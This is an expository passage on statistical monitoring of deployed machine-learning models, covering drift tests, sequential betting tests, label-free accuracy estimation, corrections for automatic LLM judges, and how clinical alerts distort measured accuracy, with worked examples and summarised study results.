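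The KS test handles one input at a time, so a record with 14 inputs needs 14 tests. It can also miss a change in how inputs relate to each other. If the heavier patients used to be the older ones and are now the younger ones, the distributions of weight and age can each stay the same.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. A formula called a kernel turns the distance between two records into a similarity, close to 1 for near-identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

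MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the recent batch − 2 × average similarity between them.

If these averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50, MMD² is 0.18. To find out whether that is large, the monitor pools all the records, splits them at random into two new batches, recalculates MMD², and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If very few of the recalculated values reach 0.18, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The number of similarities to calculate grows with the square of the number of records, so the method is slow on large samples.

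Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new. The team trains it on half the records and tests it on the other half. If 100 old and 100 new records are held out and nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and it will get 112 or more of the 200 right about one time in twenty. Staff can also look at the records it most confidently labels as new for an idea of what changed. Because half the data goes into training, the method is weak when there are few records.

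The last approach is to compare the model's outputs over time. For the alarm in the previous section, the fall in prevalence from 7% to 2% lowers the number of alerts from 98 to 71 per 1,000 patients. A team can see this drop without any confirmed diagnoses. Output tests are also unaffected by input changes that make no difference to the model, but they cannot reveal errors that leave the outputs looking normal.

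Language models can fail in this way. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) followed GPT-4o-mini through 30 long dialogues in which its accuracy collapsed early. A measure of how consistent its replies were fell slowly from 0.79 to 0.64, long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. The replies became more alike as the model failed, so a monitor designed to detect erratic replies would have missed the failure.

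### "Failing Loudly"

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods in *Failing Loudly*, which later studies still cite. They used two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They altered the test sets by adding noise, rotating and zooming the images, removing many examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They then tested whether each method could detect the shift from samples of 10 to 10,000 images, at a 5% significance level, over five random splits of the data.

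An image consists of hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduced it to a few numbers. One used the outputs of a classifier trained on the original images. The researchers then either ran a KS test on each number or applied MMD to all of them together. For the KS tests, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

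| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD after an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The figures are the share of shifts each method detected, averaged over all the kinds of shift. Testing the model's outputs worked best overall, and the researchers were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD. Detection rates varied widely between shifts, though. With 20 or more images, the output test always caught a set of distorted images that were all zeros, but it caught slight noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

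Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. When a model trained on photographs of objects taken from one side received photographs taken from the other, the tests detected the change, but the model was as accurate as before. The tests also found a difference (*p* = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers had treated as random samples from one source. The sixes lean slightly differently in the two sets, but this makes no noticeable difference to accuracy.

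Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggested following up by having a person label the images that the old-or-new classifier is most confident are new. If the model gets many of them wrong, the team treats the shift as harmful. This still requires some labels, but far fewer than checking a random sample.

### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 found

Later studies have not produced a clear winner. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, tested detectors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10, and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. With 50 unlabelled cases and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detection rates were:

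| Method | Heart records | Photographs | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier for old and new cases | 98% | 4% | 59% |

The classifier was nearly perfect on the heart records, but on the photographs all three methods did about as badly as random alarms. The photographs differ only subtly from the originals, yet models do worse on them.

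Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared off-the-shelf software for detecting shifts in aerial and satellite images. A classifier that was 98% accurate on images from its own collection was 84% accurate on images from another. Most tests detected the change more often as the batch grew from 16 to 64 images. The Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the KS test, did well even with 16, while a method based on the Hellinger distance needed many more. Small batches matter for a drone because it has to wait while it collects each one. However, the study scored the tests on the share of shifted batches that set off an alarm, so a test that always sounded the alarm would have scored perfectly.

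In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records in which nothing changed. With an alarm level of 0.2, the PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. Under the chi-squared rule, an unchanged input with 50 records in ten groups exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time, so at least one of the 14 inputs will exceed it almost every day.

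Singh recommends the KS test as a default because it gave few false alarms and caught up to 90% of the days with a strong shift, while MMD caught almost none. But Singh shifted only one input, age, which favours a test that examines inputs one at a time. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's tables give identical figures with and without it. Fourteen uncorrected KS tests a day should have produced far more false alarms than the tables show, so the software may have applied the correction both times.

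The clearest evidence on what these alarms mean comes from a study of chest X-ray classifiers. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) examined two classifiers that reduce each X-ray to 1,024 internal numbers and calculate 18 outputs from them. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in that calculation. The researchers made six such changes, and every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. MMD on a summary of the internal numbers set off an alarm all six times, while MMD on the outputs never did. The first monitor correctly detected a change, but the change could not have affected any diagnosis.

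The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The monitor of internal numbers detected 97% of the alterations and the output monitor 52%. However, the internal numbers were no better than a simple average at predicting how much the classifiers' probabilities would worsen, while three measures based on the outputs were clearly better. The internal numbers were best at predicting a different kind of harm, a loss in the ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. A team therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters to it before choosing what to monitor. Both classifiers read these X-rays rather poorly even before the alterations, but the researchers found the same mismatch between detectable and harmful changes in two better classifiers.

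Input tests can raise alarms over harmless changes and miss harmful ones. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that estimate the state of a radio channel, an input test raised alarms in 43% of the batches from one harmless condition but only 13% of those from a severely harmful one. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged, so the KS test and the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave no reliable alarm, although the classifier's PPV fell substantially.

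Input tests are more useful for catching faults in the data and changes that nobody has told the monitoring team about. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring in medicine, describes a study in which MMD detected subtle changes that COVID-19 caused in chest X-rays.

### Why a daily test misleads

A 5% significance level means that a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If a team runs the test daily for 30 days and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A team that tests 14 inputs separately each day runs 420 tests over the same period and should expect about 21 false alarms if nothing has changed.

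Real days are not fully independent, partly because the monitor compares each one with the same baseline. If that baseline contains unusually few old patients, the patients on every later day will look too old. The figure can therefore differ from 79%, but the risk still accumulates. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a single sample will eventually give a false alarm if a team repeats it on an endless stream of data.

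*Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect change in systems where one language model grades another's work. The monitor repeatedly had the grader mark examples from a fixed set to check whether the grader's standards had changed. A rolling test of the average grade, which the paper calls the industry default, gave false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A carefully calibrated classical method for detecting change reduced these rates to 8% and 3%, but it caught a small real change in the grader only 8% and 40% of the time.

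The Bonferroni correction also works here. Testing at the 0.17% significance level each day keeps the chance of any false alarm in 30 days below 5%. But each daily test becomes much less sensitive, and the team has to decide in advance how many days it will monitor, which makes little sense for a system with no planned end date.

### Tests that stay valid whenever one looks

Sequential tests solve this problem by accumulating evidence from one record to the next. One common design treats monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true.

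For example, suppose half of the baseline patients are over 60, and the monitor bets 20% of its money that each new patient will be too. Its money is multiplied by 1.2 if the patient is over 60 and by 0.8 if not. If nothing has changed, the two outcomes are equally likely and the money stays the same on average. If the team sets the alarm at 20 times the starting amount, Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the team checks the total after every patient indefinitely. If 70% of new patients are now over 60, the money grows by about 6% per patient and typically sets off the alarm after about 50 patients.

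This example assumes that the team knows the true median age, but it has only a sample. Kuang and Xia (2026) worked out the fair odds for a fixed baseline sample in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*. Four baseline ages, for example, divide the range of possible ages into five slots. If nothing has changed, the first new patient is equally likely to fall into any of them. If that patient falls into the top slot, the second patient has a 2 in 6 chance of falling there and a 1 in 6 chance for each of the other slots, because a slot that already contains a new patient is probably wide. In general, with *n* baseline values, the chance that new patient number *t* falls into a given slot is (1 + the number of earlier new patients in it) / (*n* + *t*). The monitor bets against these odds and adjusts the size and direction of its bets as it goes.

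Kuang and Xia tested the method on badly corrupted photographs, using a classifier's uncertainty about each image as the signal. With a baseline of only 20 clean images, the monitor detected the corruption in 80% of trials by the 28th image. The closest earlier method with a fixed baseline had not reached 80% after 5,000 images.

A monitor that bets on values becoming higher or lower almost never detects that they have become more spread out, so Kuang and Xia also split the money between two kinds of bet. A small baseline limits detection too, because new records add no information about the old population. If values shift by half a standard deviation and the baseline has 20 records, Kuang and Xia's formula shows that no test with this kind of guarantee can detect the shift more than about 72% of the time, however long it runs. With 100 baseline records, the limit is above 99.9%.

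A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one planned look at the data. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that these sequences stay valid even if people use the results to decide whether to stop or continue. A hospital could compute one for the share of patients over 70 and act once the entire interval lies above, say, 25%. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, so the hospital has to wait longer for an answer.

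### Data change and performance loss as separate hypotheses

A valid test is of little use if it tests the wrong hypothesis. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that medical monitoring must distinguish between two hypotheses. For the data, the null hypothesis, or default assumption, is that the distribution is the same before and after deployment, and the alternative is that it differs in any way. For a performance measure *M*, such as accuracy, the null hypothesis is that *M* has fallen by no more than τ (tau), a tolerance that the team sets on clinical grounds.

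Suppose a model was 90% accurate before deployment, τ is 3 percentage points, and the model gets 860 of 1,000 recent cases right. If the 90% figure is exact, accuracy has almost certainly fallen, since chance alone would rarely produce a drop of 4 points. But chance could easily turn a true drop of 3 points into an observed drop of 4. The team would need to observe a drop of nearly 5 points to reject the second null hypothesis at the 5% level.

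Dolin and colleagues propose that a team first test whether the data have changed. If they have, the team tests the model's performance. If performance has fallen too far, the team looks for the patients most affected and collects more labels for them. Dolin and colleagues prefer this to letting a model update itself continuously, partly because regulators need a fixed version to examine and because a model that keeps learning can get worse unnoticed. Their proposal covers only predictive models, and they list language models as future work.

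Keeping the two hypotheses separate seems clearly right, and the X-ray experiments support it. The order of the tests is harder to defend. If the procedure tests performance only after a data alarm, it misses every harmful shift that the first test misses. On Nguyen and colleagues' photographs, it would catch at most about one in ten harmful shifts. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept shift in the first stage, but it needs correct labels, and a hospital that has those could test performance directly. It would be better to check performance on a regular schedule with whatever labels are available, and to use data alarms to decide when to collect more. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a system that does the second part by asking experts for labels after a KS test detects a change.

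The authors also criticise betting methods related to Kuang and Xia's for assuming that records arrive in no meaningful order, which is often false in hospitals. Much the same criticism applies to their own tests, which assume that records within each period are independent. If a flu outbreak fills a ward with similar patients for a week, either kind of test could wrongly signal a lasting change.

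### Does every test fire with enough data?

A common and mathematically correct objection to input tests is that they always report a change once there are enough data. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) sets out a formal property that designers want in a detector, namely that the probability of a correct decision approaches 1 as the sample grows. No two real populations are exactly the same, so the correct decision is always to report a change, and a detector with this property will almost certainly do so once the sample is large enough. If the share of women among a hospital's patients moves from 50% to 50.2%, a standard test with a large baseline will detect the change about half the time after 240,000 patients, and almost always after a few million.

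This also happens with much smaller samples. In the wireless study, averaging the input test over five batches instead of one raised the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm from 31% to 53%, because the additional data made the test more sensitive to changes that did not matter.

One reply is to test whether a change exceeds a minimum size, rather than whether it exists. A team could require strong evidence that the true PSI is above 0.1, and *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* gives formulas for planning how many records that would take. This stops the alarms about trivial changes, but it doesn't connect the size of a change to its harm. In the age example, a PSI of 0.063 went with a quarter more mistakes.

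Dolin and colleagues' second hypothesis is a better reply to the objection. If the true loss of accuracy is 1 point and τ is 3 points, more data make a false alarm less likely. This works only if τ reflects what matters to patients. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, counts a shift as harmful when accuracy falls by more than sampling noise could explain, which is 4.8 points for 1,280 cases. With a hundred times as many cases, the same rule would give a limit of about half a point, and the objection would apply again.

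The objection is strongest for systems with millions of users. A hospital ward that admits 50 patients a week has the opposite problem, because its tests will miss many changes that matter. In both cases, the performance test requires correct answers, or at least a good estimate of how often the model is wrong.

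## Estimating accuracy when correct answers are late, missing or altered

A team can rarely count a deployed model's mistakes directly. Some correct answers arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) mentions frauds discovered only through a later chargeback and loan defaults that happen months after the lending decision. Other answers stay unknown unless someone pays an expert to check the case. The model can also change the answer, as when a doctor acts on its warning and prevents the event it predicted.

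### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. If those probabilities are right, their average equals the accuracy, so a model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers should get about 900 right. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, which makes the average higher than the true accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple alternative called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 labelled test cases right. The team finds the confidence level that exactly 900 of those cases exceed, say 0.70. If 820 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The model doesn't have to be right on those same 820 cases. The estimate is correct as long as there are as many wrong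 answers above 0.70 as right answers at or below it. The threshold was chosen so that these numbers match on the labelled data, but they may not match on the new data.

On a newer set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10, this estimate was off by 2.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for average confidence. It did much worse when the new images contained kinds of object that were missing from the training data, as when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds is shown others. The average error was 11 points in one such test and 18 in another. The method was still more accurate than the others tested there, but an error of 18 points is too large for the estimate to be much use.

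Rare classes also make confidence-based estimates less accurate. A network trained on few examples of a rare disease tends to be underconfident when it predicts that disease and overconfident when it predicts a common one, so a single confidence threshold suits neither. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each predicted class. This cut the average error of the thresholded estimate from 4.4 to 3.5 points across two sets of photographs and a set of skin lesion images from several institutions. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes of photograph, class-by-class versions of the confidence methods reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

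They also estimated measures other than accuracy, which matter more for an alarm. Across the methods they extended, the average error fell from 20 to 15 points for sensitivity and from 31 to 27 points for PPV. A hospital with a tolerance of 3 points could not base a decision on estimates with errors this large. The estimates are more useful for noticing a large drop while the hospital waits for diagnoses.

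### Why every such estimate needs an assumption

Better engineering can reduce these errors, but Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. Accuracy depends partly on P(*y* | *x*), the link between inputs and answers, while unlabelled data provide information only about P(*x*), the distribution of inputs.

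For example, take a crude alarm that flags every patient with a fever. In testing, 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, and 160 of those had a fever, as did 160 of the 800 healthy patients. The alarm made 200 mistakes, an error rate of 20%. Now 440 of 1,000 patients have a fever instead of 320. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | Sick patients | False alarms | Missed cases | Error rate |
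|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patients have fevers, and a patient with a fever is as likely to be sick as before (covariate shift) | 253 | 220 | 33 | 25% |
| The disease has become twice as common (label shift) | 400 | 120 | 80 | 20% |
| A harmless virus has given 120 healthy patients a fever (concept shift) | 200 | 280 | 40 | 32% |

The unlabelled records are identical in all three rows. A model with well-calibrated probabilities would be 50% sure about each patient with a fever and 94% sure about the others, so its average confidence would imply an error rate of 25% in each row. That estimate is correct only for covariate shift. A team that estimates accuracy from confidence is therefore making an assumption about the cause of the change, knowingly or not.

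A fair reason to use the thresholded estimate is that real shifts are not arbitrary, and it did well on most of the shifts in the benchmarks. But a team can't tell from unlabelled data whether its own shift resembles those, so it needs other information, such as knowledge of what changed or a small number of correct answers.

### Replaying the change on old records

Leest and colleagues take the first route, using the records that data pipelines already keep of their own operation. Their running example is a music streaming service that uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave. The data may show less listening because subscribers are listening less, in which case more of them are likely to leave. The data will also show less listening if a lookup between two database tables fails and the system fills the gaps with zeros, even though subscribers are as active as before.

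Existing methods assume one cause or the other. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new ones, which suits a real change in behaviour. A method based on optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and reuses the old labels, which suits a recording fault. The researchers simulated each cause and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, in points out of 100:

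| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| The lookup failed for half of them | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method works when the change has the cause it assumes. If the change has a different cause or a mixture of causes, the method's estimate is worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

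Counterfactual model testing reproduces both causes on old records with known answers. The team first checks the pipeline's logs to see which faults have occurred and how often, for example that the lookup failed for half the subscribers. It then introduces the same faults into the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. Next, it reweights the old records to match the current subscribers, using only inputs unaffected by the faults. Finally, it runs the model on these records and scores its predictions against the known answers. To estimate how much a repair would improve accuracy, the team repeats the test without that fault and compares the scores.

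The researchers tried this on 12 standard prediction tasks and three datasets that run over time, adding six kinds of faults, including missing fields, stale data and changed codes. When data were missing, the combined method's estimate of the subscriber model's F1 score was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. On the 12 standard tasks, the errors were 2.6, 4.0 and 4.8. The combined method was usually the best, but for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

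They also followed the subscriber model through 12 simulated weeks with five faults. Correct answers arrive only after 37 days, so a team relying on them would have been more than five weeks behind. In week 6 the subscriber profile lookup was failing for a substantial share of records, but fixing it would have helped little. A less conspicuous error in payment types did more damage. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the F1 score.

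The method also missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The added faults had not caused it, and the researchers don't know what did. The theorem gives reason to expect such misses, because reweighting can't reproduce a change in how subscribers with the same recorded inputs behave. Most of the evidence also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers created the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, specified which ones had occurred when they applied the method. When four faults occurred at once, the estimates got worse as the researchers specified fewer of them.

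### An alarm based on checked cases

If a team can obtain at least some correct answers, it no longer has to guess the kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this situation. It ignores changes in the inputs and asks only whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance. The alarm sounds when

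lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the past error rate + tolerance.

Suppose a model got 100 of 1,000 labelled test cases wrong. Its true error rate could be a little over 10%, so the team uses an upper bound of, say, 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the current error rate is above 17.5%. This lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the team can recalculate it after every checked case without accumulating false alarms. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the data keep drifting, as long as the cases are independent.

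If the true error rate has risen to 25%, the team would need to check about 130 cases for an ordinary confidence bound to rule out 17.5%, and more for a bound that stays valid at every moment. If the rate has risen to 16%, the increase exceeds the tolerance, but the alarm will probably never sound, however many cases the team checks, because 16% is below 17.5%. The team can narrow this gap only by starting with a larger labelled baseline.

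The researchers tested the rule on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or shifted them within the frame. Only shifting consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes.

When conditions keep changing, the rule tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm. If the model is wrong about 10% of the first 1,000 checked cases and 25% of those that follow, the average reaches 17.5% only after another 1,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every case and sounds the alarm when any test does. But this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average wait for one is guaranteed only to be at least 20 cases. A team that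 wants a guaranteed average of at least 10,000 cases has to set the chance at 0.01%, which makes each test slower. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) adds that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

The test remains valid when answers arrive late, and it can take them in batches whenever they come, but the alarm is delayed by the same amount. The main drawback is the work of checking.

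### Correcting an automatic judge

Many teams use a second model to check outputs, because it can check thousands while a person checks a few. Its verdicts may be wrong in ways nobody has measured. Prediction-powered inference estimates accuracy from the automatic verdicts and uses a small sample of human ones to correct the estimate.

Suppose an automatic judge examines 10,000 outputs that no person has checked and marks 8% of them wrong. On another 200 outputs, chosen at random, people find errors in 12% and the judge in 9%. The judge's rate is therefore 3 points too low on the outputs where people can check it, and the corrected estimate for the system is

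8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%.

The judge marked 9% of the 200 outputs wrong but only 8% of the much larger sample, so the 200 probably include slightly more errors than usual by chance. The calculation adjusts the 12% error rate that people found to allow for this.

How much the judge helps depends on whether it finds the same errors as people. Take two judges that both mark 18 of the 200 outputs wrong, where people find 24 errors:

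| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors among its 18 | 17 | 9 |
| Corrected estimate | 11% | 11% |
| Standard error (typical chance error) | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |

The estimate based on the 200 human checks alone has a standard error of 2.3 points. Adding judge A makes it as precise as about 500 human checks would be without a judge. Adding judge B makes it less precise than using no judge, although judge B's overall rate looks just as good as judge A's.

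Giving a weak judge less weight solves this. With a weight η (eta), the estimate becomes η × 8% + 12% − η × 9%, so the judge has no effect at a weight of 0 and its full effect at a weight of 1. The best weight depends mainly on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. Here it is about 0.99 for judge A and 0.46 for judge B, which gives an estimate of 11.5% for B with a standard error of 2.1 points. The estimate remains unbiased only if the team sets the weight from earlier data. Otherwise, the team would be fitting the weight to the same chance variation it wants to remove.

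In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use this corrected estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The human checks correct the judge's bias at every step, so the limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is, and a bad judge only delays the alarm.

In their experiments, each step supplied one case with a correct answer and 15 without. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to the photographs given to a classifier. In the second, they monitored a small language model that answered questions, and gave it harder questions from step 200 onward. They used another language model's answers to the same questions in place of the missing correct answers.

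| | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with the corrected estimate | Alarm with correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

A method that used no correct answers raised no alarm for the photographs during the experiment. With a stronger second model, GPT-4.1, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450 on average.

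These gains are real but modest. In the language model experiment, the corrected estimate saved about 30 human checks but needed about 8,000 automatic ones. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, much looser than the usual 5%, and a stricter limit would make every alarm later. They attribute the limited gain to the confidence bound. An error rate always lies between 0 and 1, but at full weight the corrected estimate from a single step can range from −1 to 2. The bound has to allow for this wider range, which offsets part of the precision that the judge adds. With a weak judge, the method can be slower than using the correct answers alone.

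The correction also assumes that people check a random sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of patients in high-income areas, who may be more likely to have a confirmed diagnosis because they can get to appointments more easily. English-speaking reviewers of a chatbot might similarly prefer to check outputs in English. Suppose half of the outputs are in English, and reviewers check 150 of those and 50 of the rest. If they find 12 errors in each group, the error rate across all 200 checked outputs is 12%. But the rates in the two groups are 8% and 24%, so the rate across all the chatbot's outputs is about 16%. The team can correct for this by weighting each checked output by one divided by its chance of being checked. If the team doesn't know those chances, it has to estimate them, and the accuracy of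 the result depends on those estimates.

### What language models get wrong as judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued for using language models as judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and simple rules can't grade open-ended answers. It also warned that a judge's scores may change when the judge model does, which would look like a change in the system under test.

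Studies from 2026 often find that automated judges agree with people most of the time. For the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), agreement was 88.3%. When the two disagreed, the judge often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry, and it rejected answers for being more specific than the official one. A system whose answers became vaguer over time could therefore appear to improve.

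Judges also differ in the direction of their mistakes. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well models remember facts about a user, researchers reviewed the errors of two judges by hand. DeepSeek-R1 passed wrong answers as correct in 21 of its 96 errors, while a judge called POLLUX did so in 2 of 77. POLLUX more often marked a correct answer as incomplete. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore change a system's measured error rate even if the system stayed the same.

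A judge's accuracy also depends on the language and the type of question. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges deciding whether a model had agreed to write misinformation typically matched people's decisions more than 85% of the time, but they did notably worse in Igbo. *JuICE* (2026) cites work in which judges often gave middling scores in languages with little training data. It also cites a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did only slightly better than chance at choosing between answers that required objective reasoning. Newer judges are probably better at this, but the systems they judge now also handle harder questions.

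Letting several judges vote probably helps less than users expect, because the judges' mistakes can overlap. If three judges each miss 30% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 22%, but if they all miss the same errors, it still misses 30%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' errors were correlated even between two different kinds of judge, and remained so when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models. Possible reasons include similar training and an overly literal reading of the instructions. The human raters also disagreed on some outputs, so some apparent judge errors may reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

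Measuring the judge's mistakes and allowing for them is more effective. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by including in the estimate how often the judge approves good outputs and how often it approves bad ones. Both rates can vary between kinds of output. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need these rates separately, because the human checks measure the judge's net error, whatever its cause. Both methods need recent human checks. If the vendor updates the judge or many new users write in Igbo, last year's 3-point correction may be wrong. Even a correct average doesn't identify which individual outputs are wrong, and someone has to find those to repair them.

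### When a warning changes the outcome

In the cases so far, the correct answer existed, even if the team had to wait or pay for it. But when a successful warning prevents the event it predicted, the team can't observe whether the event would have happened without the warning.

Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate under usual care. An alarm flags 60 of them, along with 100 patients who would have been fine. Its true sensitivity is 60%. Doctors treat the flagged patients, and 30 of the 60 don't deteriorate after all. The hospital's records now show 70 patients who deteriorated, of whom the alarm had flagged 30, so measured sensitivity is 43%. The 30 patients it helped to save count as false alarms. The better the treatment works, the worse the alarm appears:

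| Share of the 60 who are saved | Patients who deteriorate | Measured sensitivity | Measured PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 of 100 = 60% | 60 of 160 = 38% |
| Half | 70 | 30 of 70 = 43% | 30 of 160 = 19% |
| Nine in ten | 46 | 6 of 46 = 13% | 6 of 160 = 4% |

If the true sensitivity is *s* and treatment saves a share *r* of the flagged patients who would have deteriorated, measured sensitivity is *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *sr*). A risk monitor would also count the saved patients as errors. When half are saved, the apparent errors rise from 140 to 170, and the monitor could sound an alarm because the system was working. More human checks would not help, since the reviewers would be checking the same altered records.

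Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look more accurate than it is. If doctors stop trying to save patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die. Sepsis alerts may also inflate apparent accuracy, by prompting the orders that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis.

Researchers call prediction "performative" when it changes the outcomes it is about. Ordinary evaluation averages the error of a model *f* over a fixed distribution of cases, *D*. When prediction is performative, the distribution depends on which model is in use, so the error of *f* has to be averaged over *D*(*f*), the distribution that arises when *f* is in use. Old records then no longer give the error of a new model, because they come from *D*(old model).

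This makes retraining risky. Suppose doctors save every patient the alarm flags. In the new records, patients with those warning signs always do well, so a model trained on that data would link the signs with low risk and stop flagging those patients. They would then deteriorate, and the next model would learn to flag them again. Retraining stabilizes only if it produces a model that fits the data collected while that model is in use, and even a stable model may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

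### Finding out what would have happened

To measure the alarm's true sensitivity, the hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without an alert, but it can't observe this for patients whose alert was issued. Lenders have a related problem because they see repayment only on the loans they grant. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls such outcomes selective labels. It notes that when outcomes are systematically hidden, the relationship between inputs and answers can appear to have changed, and that average results can conceal much worse performance for groups whose outcomes are rarely recorded.

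The simplest remedy is to withhold all alerts for a while as the model calculates scores that nobody sees. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham this way. Doing this before a launch raises little ethical concern, because patients receive the care they would have had anyway. But the result describes only the period before the launch, and switching off a working alarm later to repeat the test would be much harder to justify, because in the example 30 more of every 100 at-risk patients would deteriorate.

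A randomised holdout, which withholds only some alerts, measures both the alarm's sensitivity and the alerts' effect with fewer assumptions than any other method. Suppose the hospital suppresses one alert in ten at random. Of the 60 flagged patients who would deteriorate without an alert, 6 get no alert, and all 6 deteriorate. Multiplying by ten gives 60. Another 40 patients deteriorate without being flagged, so the hospital correctly calculates sensitivity as 60 out of 100, or 60%. To measure the alerts' effect, it compares the 16 flagged patients without an alert, of whom 6 deteriorate (38%), with the 144 who had one, of whom 27 deteriorate (19%).

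Three of those six patients would have been saved if their alerts had not been withheld. The estimate is also rough, because the count of six could easily have been four or eight by chance, giving a sensitivity of 50% or 67%. A more precise estimate requires withholding more alerts or continuing for longer.

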